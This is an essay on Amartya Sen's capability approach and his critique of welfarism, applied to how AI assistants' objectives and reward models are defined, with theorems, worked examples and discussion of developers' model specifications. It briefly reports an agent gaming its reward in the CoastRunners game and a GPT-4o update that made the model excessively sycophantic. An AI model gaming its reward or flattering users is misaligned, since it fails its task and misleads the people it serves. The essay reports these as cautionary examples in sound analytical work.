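# The capability approach and the critique of welfarism as a basis for AI objectives

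## Utility as what people choose and utility as how well they live

The capability approach judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, for example whether they can eat properly, get about, read, and take part in the life around them. The economist Amartya Sen proposed it, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed her own version. Economists had mostly measured well-being by how far people get what they prefer or how content they feel, and Sen argued that both measures leave out too much. He was criticizing welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities of the people in it.

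That dispute developed in debates about poverty, inequality and public policy. It also applies to AI because a system meant to benefit people needs some measure of benefit, and the usual methods base that measure on people's preferences. Some researchers now propose using capabilities instead. It is an open question whether this would solve the problem with preferences or only shift it to the choice of which capabilities to count.

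### What an AI system maximises

In AI, an objective is the quantity a system is trained to maximise. The simplest example is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over the long run. Whoever writes the reward decides what counts as success, sometimes by accident. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went in circles, scoring heavily, and never finished the race.

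Nobody can write down a rule that scores how good a conversation is, so chatbot developers learn one from people. They show human raters pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters tend to pick. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

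### One word, two quantities

Economists have long called such numbers "utility", and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

Representational utility assigns numbers to options so that higher numbers go to the options an agent prefers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 5 and 0. Theorems going back to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944 show that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions. Choices between gambles narrow down which numbers fit, because they show how much risk of getting water the person will accept for a chance of tea. But even these numbers only represent the person's choices and don't measure how well their life is going.

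Utility can also mean well-being, or how well a person's life goes for that person. In the 1950s, economists were still arguing over whether utility measures welfare on a scale that allows comparison between people or only represents each person's ranking of options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention that debate in a footnote to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They find a similar inconsistency among AI researchers, who sometimes treat reward as what is desirable in itself, sometimes as a learning signal, and sometimes as a way of specifying a goal.

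The arithmetic of a reward model makes it fairly clear which quantity it supplies. The standard assumption about raters, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, is that they pick the better-scoring answer most of the time but not always. For two answers A and B with scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$,

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably the raters choose. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of one point means that raters pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Add ten points to every answer and no probability changes. The scale therefore has no level at which the user is doing well or badly. A wide gap between two answers means that raters choose predictably between them, which is not the same as one answer doing the user much more good: a clumsy sentence that every rater notices can cost more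 points than a subtle medical error that few of them catch.

### Mira and her three assistants

In an invented example, Mira, an older woman with weak legs and fading sight, can have one of three AI assistants. Serve runs one fixed routine for her, Enable helps her do things herself in several ways, and Gadgets provides several devices that are of little use to her. Mira says she prefers Serve.

Based on her statement, Serve ranks highest in her representational utility, but that doesn't settle whether it is best for her well-being. Perhaps she knows herself well, finds a routine restful and doesn't want to spend her strength on chores. Or she may never have seen anything like Enable, or may have given up expecting to do much for herself. A system that acts on her preference gives her Serve in all of these situations, including some where it is bad for her.

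Suppose the designers have the system pursue Mira's well-being directly. They then need a theory of what her well-being consists in. If it is comfort, Serve may still be the better assistant; if it includes doing things for herself, Enable probably is. Whoever chooses the theory therefore more or less chooses the assistant, bypassing Mira, who had already given her answer. Satisfying a person's preferences may not serve her well, and pursuing her well-being requires someone to decide what it consists in. The rest of the argument about objectives for AI assistants depends on these two difficulties.

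Gabriel considers a repair in which the system acts on the preferences a person would have if she were informed and reasoned well. He observes that people prefer things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction, or because they give the future too little weight; some of their preferences concern how other people should live, and some are malicious. The repair deals with the Mira who has never seen Enable, but it does less for the others. On the view that Gabriel takes from Hume, a person could be fully informed and reason flawlessly about means and still have any end, including a self-destructive one. The designers would also be correcting preferences instead of reading them off behaviour, which again requires a standard.

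Gabriel is more hopeful about well-being as a target, though he finds it incomplete because it does not settle trade-offs between people or whose interests count. He thinks disagreement about well-being is relatively narrow, as most people accept certain core elements of a good life, among them health, security, nutrition, education, autonomy and social relationships. He refers to the capability tradition for a worked-out version. His view seems right about what belongs on the list, but it is much less obvious in the case of Mira, who has weak legs and wants everything done for her. People who put both security and autonomy on the list can still disagree about which should give way in her case.

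Sen's concept of an informational basis helps locate the problem. The informational basis of a method of evaluation is the set of facts the method may use, and the method must judge equal any two situations that are alike in those facts. Someone who chooses a flat by rent alone must treat two flats at the same rent as equal, even if one is at street level and the other is up five flights of stairs. Suppose two women in Mira's position rank the three assistants identically, but one tried all three for a month before deciding, while the other assumes that anything she attempts by herself will end in a fall. If the informational basis contains only preference rankings, the method has to recommend the same assistant to both. More careful implementation or better inference from the same rankings cannot change this, because the method may not use the fact that separates the two women.

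### The critique in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the prevailing outlook "preferentist" and break it into four theses:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
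- An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their preferences added together.

Few researchers would sign all four, and the paper presents them as a cluster of views of which most approaches assume two or more.

Much of the critique rests on how little information a preference contains. Formally, a preference orders two options without including the reason for the order. It may stand for a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement that one option is better overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as health, beauty or helpfulness, and that a system that lacks information about these will extrapolate badly to new options. For example, Mira would rank the original three assistants the same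 way whether she prefers Serve because she is afraid of falling or because she likes being left in peace. But in the first case she might be delighted with a fourth assistant that steadies her while she does things herself, and in the second she would hate it.

Behaviour is also poor evidence of people's reasons for choosing. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples above oranges explains the purchases, but so does an absurd one that gives a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Ruling out the second requires assumptions about human motives, which the purchases don't provide. The paper also questions whether people can compare any two options, as assigning each option a single number presupposes. Its example is a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom.

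Preferences also change. When they change only because a person has learned something, the system can aim at what she would want if she knew more. But when they change because of an oppressive or addictive environment, or because she has taken up a new way of life, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and the preferences alone don't determine which set the system should act on. If it acts on whatever she wants at the moment, it may change those wants in ways she would not welcome.

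The part of the critique most relevant to current practice concerns raters in RLHF, who usually judge how good a response is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions. This differs from judging what they would enjoy or what they think best overall. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The combined answers may track the users' immediate welfare quite well but badly misstate what the same people would conclude after considering the legal and moral issues. A reward model trained on such answers reflects whichever question the developers asked.

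Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep reward models for tasks such as shopping, planning a trip or checking homework, where people are generally willing to trade one value off against another and a single score is enough. For a general assistant that accompanies someone over years, they propose aiming instead at the ideal of a good assistant, defined by standards that the affected parties would negotiate. Such an assistant does not assume it knows for certain what the person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her decide with good information and does not pretend to know which option is better. It pays attention to the values behind her requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and takes account of other people.

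The point about raters seems hard for a defender of preferences to deny, since one can check it against the questions that raters receive. But it also softens the charge. If developers have in effect been training systems to meet standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness all along, as the paper says, then existing practice is less preferentist than its descriptions suggest, and the remaining disagreement is over who sets the standards. The defender can also reply that Mira's preference, however thin, is at least hers, while every richer target brings in someone else's opinion of her life.

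The ideal of the good assistant partly answers that reply, because it leaves the decision with Mira. It doesn't fully solve the designers' problem, because an assistant that declines to say whether Serve or Enable is better still has to either carry out the task for her or help her through it. After a year of one or the other, she will be able to do different things. The paper makes a good case against bare preferences, but it describes its arguments as brief by design. It says society will have to settle collectively what good assistance involves, so the question of what should replace bare preferences is left to a process that does not yet exist.

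### What developers ask of their models

Some AI companies have published working answers. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, tells models to honour users' requests unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts, and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It also places as many rules as it can at the level that users can most easily override, and gives avoiding paternalism as one reason. OpenAI's February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes the aim as empowering users "to make their own best decisions", which includes giving them critical feedback.

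OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI argues that if models obeyed or refused according to the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. But the same post commits OpenAI to optimising responses for user benefit, rather than for revenue or time on the site that does the user no good. Benefit is a matter of well-being, so applying this commitment requires some view of what benefits people.

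According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section to the document in October 2025 that reflects part of that view. The section, on supporting people's connections to the wider world, discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. It sits at the root level of the document, so users cannot switch it off. The assistant is therefore not supposed to encourage emotional dependence, even in a user who sincerely wants it to. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should relate to teenagers.

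Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives well-being a more central place. Claude is meant to weigh a user's long-term flourishing alongside the immediate request, and to respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection.

Documents of this sort describe intentions, and training can fail to achieve them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic.

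A model that followed OpenAI's text would probably give Mira Serve, perhaps after making sure she knew about Enable. The rule on isolation and emotional reliance does not obviously cover a household routine. Under Anthropic's wording, the answer would depend on whether she would endorse the arrangement on reflection. Someone would have to judge how much reflection is enough and what experience of the alternatives she would need.

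## Welfarism and Sen's case against judging by utility alone

To judge whether Serve is good for Mira, an evaluator needs some fact about her besides her request. Sen long argued with utilitarian economists about which facts an evaluator may use. He divided utilitarianism into parts and aimed most of his criticism at one of them, rather than rejecting the whole theory.

### Three claims inside utilitarianism

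Utilitarianism, in its familiar form, tells people to do whatever produces the greatest total happiness. In a passage from 1987, which Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes in order to dispute it, Sen divides the doctrine into three requirements:

- Consequentialism: the goodness of the resulting states of affairs determines which actions, rules and institutions to choose.
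- Welfarism: only people's utilities determine how good a state of affairs is.
- Sum-ranking, or adding up: to assess the utilities in a state, look only at their total.

A person can hold any one of these without the others. Someone who judges a society by the utility of its worst-off member is a welfarist who does not add utilities together. Someone who thinks a forest that nobody will ever visit makes the world better can be a consequentialist but not a welfarist.

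Economists stopped summing utilities long before most of them questioned welfarism. Suzumura (2016) traces this change in *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism*. In the standard account, Arthur Pigou, who published *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920, sought to maximise the sum of everyone's utility, though Suzumura doubts that this captures Pigou's more practical aim. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins objected that no observation could objectively establish that one person's utility exceeds another's. Paul Samuelson later recalled that economists of that generation "felt themselves to be naked in a cold world". In 1938 Abram Bergson replaced the sum with a social welfare function, which Samuelson popularised. The function, $f(u_1(x), \ldots, u_n(x))$, ranks states $x$ by the individual utilities in them. It need not add those utilities, but in this form it depends on nothing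 else, so it is as welfarist as the sum it replaced.

### The welfarism theorem

Write $u_i(x)$ for the utility of person $i$ in the state of affairs $x$. Within a single society, welfarism requires the following:

$$\text{if } u_i(x) = u_i(y) \text{ for every person } i, \text{ then } x \text{ and } y \text{ are equally good.}$$

Economists call this condition Pareto indifference. Under the weak Pareto principle, $x$ is better than $y$ if everyone strictly prefers $x$. Sen's definition of welfarism includes something close to both, since he requires goodness to depend only on utilities and to increase with them.

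Social choice theorists usually want a rule that yields a ranking for every possible profile, not just for one society. A profile lists one utility function for each person. Such a rule is fully welfarist if it ranks lists of utilities the same way in every profile. If the utilities (5, 9) rank above (6, 6) in one profile, they do so in every profile, whoever has them and whatever brought them about.

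Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits the central result to d'Aspremont and Gevers and to Sen, who both published it in 1977. Three conditions on the rule, in a world with at least three possible states, are enough to imply full welfarism:

- Universal domain: the rule produces a ranking for every possible profile.
- Pareto indifference, as above.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks $x$ against $y$ depends only on people's utilities in $x$ and $y$, and not on their utilities in other states.

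The proof builds a profile that connects two others. Suppose that in one profile state $x$ gives two people the utilities (5, 9), state $y$ gives them (6, 6), and the rule puts $x$ above $y$. In a different profile, state $z$ gives them (5, 9) and state $w$ gives them (6, 6). By the theorem, the rule must put $z$ above $w$.

Universal domain allows a third profile, in which $x$ and $z$ both give (5, 9) while $y$ and $w$ both give (6, 6). By independence, $x$ is above $y$ there too, because the utilities at those two states have not changed. By Pareto indifference, $x$ and $z$ are equally good, and so are $y$ and $w$, so $z$ is above $w$ by transitivity. By independence again, $z$ is also above $w$ in the profile they came from, because their utilities are the same there. If the two pairs share a state, the same argument uses a further state, which is why the theorem needs a third one.

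No step uses information about what $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ are like. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) proved a version in which the non-welfare facts may also vary from profile to profile.

The theorem is a weaker defence of welfarism than it looks, because one of its premises, Pareto indifference, is already welfarism for a single society. Anyone who believes that equal utilities can hide an important difference will reject that premise, so the theorem gives them no reason to accept welfarism. It does show how little a person has to accept beyond Pareto indifference to end up using the same formula for every society.

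### Dividing an income of 100

Sen's best-known case against utilitarianism comes from his lecture *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), in which he compared several ideas of equality. He imagines dividing a fixed income between a person he calls a "pleasure-wizard" and a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income.

Suppose there are 100 units to divide, the disabled person receives $a$ and the other receives $b$. Take their utilities to be $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{a}$ and $\sqrt{b}$, so that each gains less from each further unit. The sum is largest where one more unit would add the same amount to either person's utility:

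$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{a}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{b}}, \quad \text{so } b = 4a, \quad a = 20, \; b = 80.$$

The disabled person gets a fifth of the income. Sen describes such a person as doubly worse off, getting less utility from the same income and also receiving less income.

Sen doesn't claim that utilitarianism always treats disabled people this way. If the disabled person had to spend the first 20 units on care and after that enjoyed income as much as anyone, with utility $\sqrt{a - 20}$, maximizing total utility would give that person 60 and the other 40. The trouble arises when someone is worse off in total and also gains less from an extra unit. Rescaling the utilities until the disabled person's extra unit counts for more doesn't help, because the numbers would then reflect a moral judgement about who should have the income, and would no longer describe how much each person gets out of it.

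The case tells against adding up but leaves welfarism alone. Other rules that look only at the two utilities divide the income quite differently.

| Rule | Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Their utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | 20 | 80 | 2.2 and 8.9 |
| Largest product of utilities | 50 | 50 | 3.5 and 7.1 |
| Highest utility for the worse-off | 80 | 20 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

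All three rules are welfarist. A welfarist who dislikes the first row can move to the third.

Sen also criticizes the third. It ignores how much people gain or lose, so it ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above 10 and 1 just as it ranks them above 4 and 1. It also ignores how many people lose, so the interests of one worst-off person outweigh those of a billion others. A compromise between the sum of utilities and the utility of the worst-off might avoid both faults, but it would still use only utilities, so Sen then asks whether utilities are enough.

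### Equal utilities in unequal situations

To test welfarism directly, we need two situations in which everyone's utility is the same but something else differs. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism, so the cases have to concern how good the situations themselves are.

Ann and Bob live in a small town. In one case, Flood, water has ruined the room where Ann took evening classes, and the town has spent the money it saved on a bus that Bob likes to ride. In the other, Ban, the room is fine and there is no bus, but the town keeps Ann out of the classes because Bob enjoys seeing people like her excluded, exactly as much as he would have enjoyed the bus. With every effect on the two of them counted, Ann's utility is 5 and Bob's is 9 in both cases, so a welfarist must say that Flood and Ban are equally good.

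The totals in the example are equal after counting everyone's utility, including any fear or resentment a ban causes and the effects of any further bans it encourages. Most real bans probably do have such effects, but pointing to them doesn't answer the example.

Ng (1990), who defends welfarism, suggests another reply, which is to apply it only to the moral assessment of consequences. A welfarist can then say that the town did wrong in Ban even though the outcome is no worse than in Flood. This is a reasonable way to judge the people who imposed the ban, but it helps less if a new mayor, who had no part in either, inherits two such towns and can put only one of them right. If the gains in utility would be the same, the welfarist has to say that it doesn't matter which town she chooses. Many people would say that she should lift the ban.

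Sen takes an argument of this kind from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that someone who enjoys other people's lesser liberty has no claim to that enjoyment. Rawls thought such pleasures were wrong in themselves because they require breaking a principle of equal liberty that people would have agreed to in advance. Sen points out that the case against welfarism requires much less. It is enough to disregard Bob's pleasure in the exclusion, or to count it for a little less than his pleasure in a bus ride. John Stuart Mill had already denied that there is "parity" between pleasures from different sources. Welfarism requires that parity because its informational basis does not include where a pleasure came from.

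The lecture has two further arguments that do not depend on nasty pleasures. Sen returns to his example of the disabled person, now giving him a cheerful disposition that makes his utility equal to everyone else's. Earlier, a rule that favours the worse-off gave him extra income because his utility was low. Under the same rule he now has no claim to extra help, although he is as disabled as before. Sen concludes that utility cannot account even for the idea of need, and he then introduces capabilities. Cheerfulness that comes from having learned to expect little raises separate problems.

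The remaining argument concerns pay. A woman can demand the same wage as the men beside her because she does the same work, without claiming that she is less happy than they are or worse off in any way. Sen finds it hard to believe that such demands, which have mattered a good deal in social movements, are only indirect ways of asking for more well-being.

The case of the cheerful disabled man suggests that utility is a poor measure of his well-being, while the equal pay case suggests that some moral claims do not rest on well-being at all. A better measure of well-being would therefore resolve the first case but not the second. It might not resolve Bob's case either, since his pleasure might be genuine and, considered by itself, good for him.

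Sen still treats pleasures and desires as relevant. He criticises Rawls for moving too far from utility by assessing people's advantage through goods such as income and rights and disregarding what those goods do for them. An evaluation based on both people's satisfaction and whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed is non-welfarist. Sen calls welfarism "an extremist position" because it excludes all non-utility facts. A single relevant non-utility fact would refute it, so welfarists have more to prove than their critics.

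### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a book

Sen's earlier and more famous argument is a theorem. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he starts from the idea that some matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, should be up to you even if most of the community has a view about them. He then shows that a very weak version of this idea conflicts with the weak Pareto principle.

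Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a D. H. Lawrence novel that had a reputation for obscenity. Prude disapproves of the book and wants nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd, who would enjoy it. Lewd wants somebody to read it, and would most like Prude to have to.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
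| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake, so his preference should decide, and nobody reading it is better. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd's preference should decide, and Lewd reading it is better. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the weak Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

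Together, these judgments rank Prude reading above Lewd reading, Lewd reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above Prude reading. The ranking is circular, so each option is worse than one of the others. The general theorem is that any rule will sometimes produce a circle like this if it satisfies the weak Pareto principle, works for every set of preferences, and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

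To leave Lewd's reading to Lewd, a rule must use the fact that two particular states differ in whether Lewd reads a book. Utilities do not contain that fact, so a welfarist rule cannot use it. Many people who reject welfarism still suppose that whatever everyone prefers must be better, and Sen's theorem shows that they cannot combine this view with even a small protected sphere for each person. In the 1979 lecture he says that concern for liberty may require giving up the Pareto principle itself.

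The usual reply is that the two can bargain. Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, both prefer this to Lewd reading it, and no right is violated because people may trade their rights away. Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* reviews the debate from 1971 (Hillinger and Lapham; Ng) to 1996 (James Buchanan; Dennis Mueller).

The bargain is a good answer to the worry that liberty leaves people stuck with an outcome neither of them likes, but a weaker answer to the theorem. A deal between the two men gives a reason to let Prude read the book once he has agreed to, but it doesn't justify ranking his reading above Lewd's merely because both men prefer it, when they have made no agreement. An official or computer program that assigned the book to Prude based only on the two rankings would be making a decision that Prude had not given up.

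*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds the same inconsistency in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that narrowing the range of preferences the rule must handle does not easily resolve it. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports a later proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict remains even if people may describe the same events differently.

### The reply from Mill and Sidgwick

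Benicourt argues that Sen is attacking a caricature of utilitarianism. Sen divides utilitarianism into a classical version, which values happiness, and a modern version, which values the satisfaction of desires, and he traces the modern version back to Henry Sidgwick. Benicourt's quotations make a convincing case that he is wrong about Sidgwick, who defined happiness as the greatest attainable surplus of pleasure over pain, much as Bentham and Mill did. She suggests that Sen confused two uses of the word "utility". Economists use it as a working assumption in describing how people behave, while utilitarian philosophers use it for the standard for judging what people do.

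Pigou, another of Sen's examples, does not fit Sen's own definition of a welfarist. He wrote that some satisfactions are in their nature better than others, and that a government might therefore be right to choose a situation with less welfare and more goodness.

The historical correction weakens Sen's argument only slightly, though. He criticizes welfarism whether utility means pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, and the cases above are much the same under either definition. Bob, for example, may enjoy Ann's exclusion or merely want it. Sen also cites Mill in support, because Mill had denied that all pleasures count equally.

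Benicourt's more interesting reply is to Sen's complaint that utilitarians value freedom and rights only for what they lead to. She answers that for the great utilitarians most rights and freedoms are a pleasure in themselves, and so are already part of happiness. If Mira likes making her own breakfast, a utilitarian counts her enjoyment, which strengthens the case for the assistant that helps her do it. If she takes no pleasure in it, the freedom to make breakfast adds nothing. Sen suggested that it might still matter whether she can, so Benicourt's reply covers only people who enjoy their freedom.

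A defender of welfarism could go further and say that freedom is part of how well a person's life goes even when she doesn't enjoy it. Ng's distinction between preference welfarism and welfare welfarism allows for something like this. The social ranking would depend only on how well each person's life goes, and "well" could include health, knowledge and independence. A measure of capabilities might then serve as the measure of welfare in a formally welfarist scheme. If exclusion is bad for Ann beyond the way it feels, her welfare is lower in Ban than in Flood, so the two towns no longer have equal welfare.

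This seems to be a welfarist's best reply, but it has the same difficulty as pursuing Mira's well-being directly, since somebody else has to decide what counts. It also doesn't cover the woman who wants equal pay because she does equal work, unless every kind of unfairness counts as a loss of welfare to its victim, in which case welfarism would rule out almost nothing.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

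The most serious challenge to Sen came from Kaplow and Shavell (2001). *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* argues that anyone who gives weight to something other than utilities must sometimes recommend a policy that everyone considers worse. They later listed the idea that social decisions should focus on people's capabilities rather than their utilities among the views this result rules out.

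In outline, the proof starts with a method of assessment that gives every state of affairs a score but is not welfarist. There must then be two states in which everyone's utility is the same but the scores differ. Suppose the method gives Flood 10 and Ban 8. Now suppose Ann and Bob each get a little more in Ban of some good that everyone wants more of, such as food. Both are then slightly better off than they would be in Flood. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the score is continuous in this good, so a small enough helping of food changes the score only slightly, perhaps from 8 to 8.1. The method still ranks Flood above Ban with extra food, although Ann and Bob both prefer the latter, so it violates the weak Pareto principle.

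Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang answered in 2003, in a comment with the same title. They accepted the proof for a society with a fixed set of preferences. But full welfarism also requires the same formula across all possible societies, and the proof establishes this only with further assumptions such as transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply with the same title, agreed but said this did not matter for their purpose, because the principles they had in mind, such as making the punishment fit the crime, already use non-utility facts within a single society. They seem to be right. A method that prefers Flood to Ban also uses such facts within a single society, as does one that ranks situations by people's capabilities whatever their utilities.

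Howard Chang, a law professor and one of the three, had already challenged the assumptions directly. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000) shows that a method can care about fairness and still respect the weak Pareto principle if it gives up either continuity or independence. The simplest such method ranks states by utilities and uses fairness only to break ties. Flood then ranks above Ban, but Ban with a spoonful more food for both ranks above Flood. This method never overrides what everyone wants, but it gives fairness almost no weight, because any difference in the utility ranking, however small, outweighs it.

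Chang's other proposal gives fairness much more weight. People have a right to the fairest available option, which is waived only if everyone prefers an alternative. Kaplow and Shavell object that even a tiny saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everyone, including the victims of the unfairness, would agree to it.

Applied to Sen's example, the scheme can reverse its ranking of two options when a third appears. Suppose that Lewd cannot read the book, perhaps because he doesn't know the language. Prude then keeps his right not to read it, and nobody reading is better than Prude reading. If Lewd can read it, he can credibly threaten to, and Prude may prefer to waive his right and read it himself, which reverses the ranking. Kaplow and Shavell call such violations of independence absurd. Chang thinks we should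 expect them if people can bargain with their rights. His view is more convincing, because what people are willing to give up usually depends on what will happen otherwise.

The theorem proves that concerns beyond utility conflict with the Pareto principle for methods whose scores change smoothly, not for all methods, as its title claims. Those methods include many that people would want to use. One can still accept the theorem and reject the Pareto principle. Sen's 1970 result had already given a reason to do so, and the example of Prude and Lewd shows the kind of unanimous preference one might discount, since each man was concerned with the other's private affairs. Ban with extra food is a harder case. If Ann understands her position and would take the food along with the exclusion, a critic who insists on Flood out of fairness to her is refusing something she wants for herself.

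The conflict is starker when a choice affects only one person. If that person is Mira and she strictly prefers Serve to Enable, then everyone affected prefers Serve, and the weak Pareto principle ranks it as better. Chang's devices don't help here, because Mira's preference settles every comparison unless she is indifferent, and only then can fairness or capabilities decide. An AI system that gave her Enable because it would leave her able to do more would violate the principle.

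The principle's verdict then depends on what "utility" means. Chang notes that Kaplow and Shavell use it as a synonym for "well-being". If utility only represents Mira's preferences, the principle favours Serve, but it has no more authority than her preferences do. If utility means well-being, the principle requires giving her whichever assistant is better for her. A designer who believes that Enable is better for her can then choose it without violating the principle, though he has to show that he is right about her life and she is wrong. The theorem does count against a designer who concedes that Serve is better for her but still prefers Enable because it leaves her able to do more.

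## Preferences that adapt to hardship or to the AI system itself

A designer who overrules Mira needs to explain how she could be wrong about her own life. One common explanation is that she has learned to want little through years of hardship. An adaptive preference is one a person holds because her options have been narrow. Sen thinks such preferences are a further reason to distrust utility, since they can make a bad situation look acceptable to the person in it. AI assistants add a complication because they can change what their users want while being scored on those users' approval.

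### How low expectations hide a loss

*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987), an essay on how families divide food, work and care, describes why people in lasting hardship might come to want less. They may not know that things could change, or may accept the established order as legitimate. Limiting their desires to what seems feasible also spares them disappointment, so the adjustment is often sensible. An earlier passage by Sen, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, gives the examples of beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and "the subdued and subjugated housewife reconciled to her role".

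His argument against utility then has three steps:

1. Lasting deprivation lowers what people expect and want.
2. Satisfaction depends partly on how far people's lives match their expectations, so deprived people report a smaller loss than they have suffered.
3. A policy that measures need by such reports sends them less help than it sends to people with smaller losses and higher hopes.

Suppose a programme helps the least satisfied people, and measures a person's satisfaction as the number of everyday activities she can manage divided by the number she expects to manage. Mira manages three and expects three, so she scores 100%. Her neighbour Tom manages six and expects ten, so he scores 60% and the programme helps him. If Mira then learns that people whose legs and eyesight are like hers manage six, and comes to expect the same, her score falls to 50%. She can do as much as before, but the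 programme would record the news as a harm.

The last step raises the same problem as Sen's example of the cheerful disabled man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) objects that being easier to satisfy is no reason to get less help. The objection is hard to reject if people adapt as completely as Mira does here. If satisfaction also depends on how much a person can do, whatever she expects, then measuring satisfaction misses less of the loss. How much it misses is an empirical question.

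Low expectations can also make the deprivation worse. Sen treats a household as a bargain between people who gain from cooperating but disagree over how to divide the gains. Someone who places little value on her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal, as will someone whose work the others don't see as a contribution. This may mean less schooling and no paid work, which weakens her position in later bargaining. Sen measures the result with facts that don't depend on how content people are, calculating that India would have had about 30 million more women in the 1980s if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's.

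### Sour grapes and lifelong habits

The standard illustration of adaptive preferences comes from the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), in which a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how the preference arose. A process that the fox neither notices nor controls lowers his opinion of the grapes and relieves his frustration. Elster contrasts this with people who deliberately train themselves to want less and be content with what is available, as a Stoic might.

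Sen's argument doesn't depend on how preferences adapt. A servant who knowingly lowers her hopes because hoping hurts is unlike the fox, but she is still overworked, and a measure of how far she gets what she wants still doesn't count her overwork.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum also considers people who never wanted what they lack, unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. Jayamma, one of the women in the book, carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years while the better-paid jobs went to men, and she did not protest. Nussbaum accepts that adaptation can also be healthy, as when a child stops wishing to fly like a bird. Telling harmful adaptation from healthy adaptation requires a view of what people should be able to do, which she takes from her list of central capabilities.

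If Mira has thought hard about her situation and resigned herself to Serve, her preference passes Elster's test, but Nussbaum could still object that she lacks something everyone should have.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objects to treating adaptive preferences as a sign that a person lacks autonomy. An official who attributes a woman's wishes to her oppression has a reason to discount whatever she says next, including her objection to being labeled as lacking autonomy. The label also falls mostly on poor women, who already have little say, and it is often wrong. A woman who gives her sons the larger share of the food may know that she is hungry but want to keep the goodwill of the only people who will support her in old age. She would choose differently if she had better options.

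Khader keeps the concept but narrows it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that arose in bad conditions, and that she would probably change in better ones. An outsider who suspects such a preference should discuss it with her. Sen's third step holds despite this objection, because a programme that relies on the hungry woman saying she is content still overlooks her hunger. But Khader's point counts against a designer who treats the hidden hunger as permission to choose for her.

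### What Indian surveys show

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) lists it as India's first public health survey. Sen made it famous by comparing the answers of widows and widowers. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one widow in forty. Widows generally had harder lives than widowers, so Sen took the gap as a sign that the women had learned not to think of themselves as unwell.

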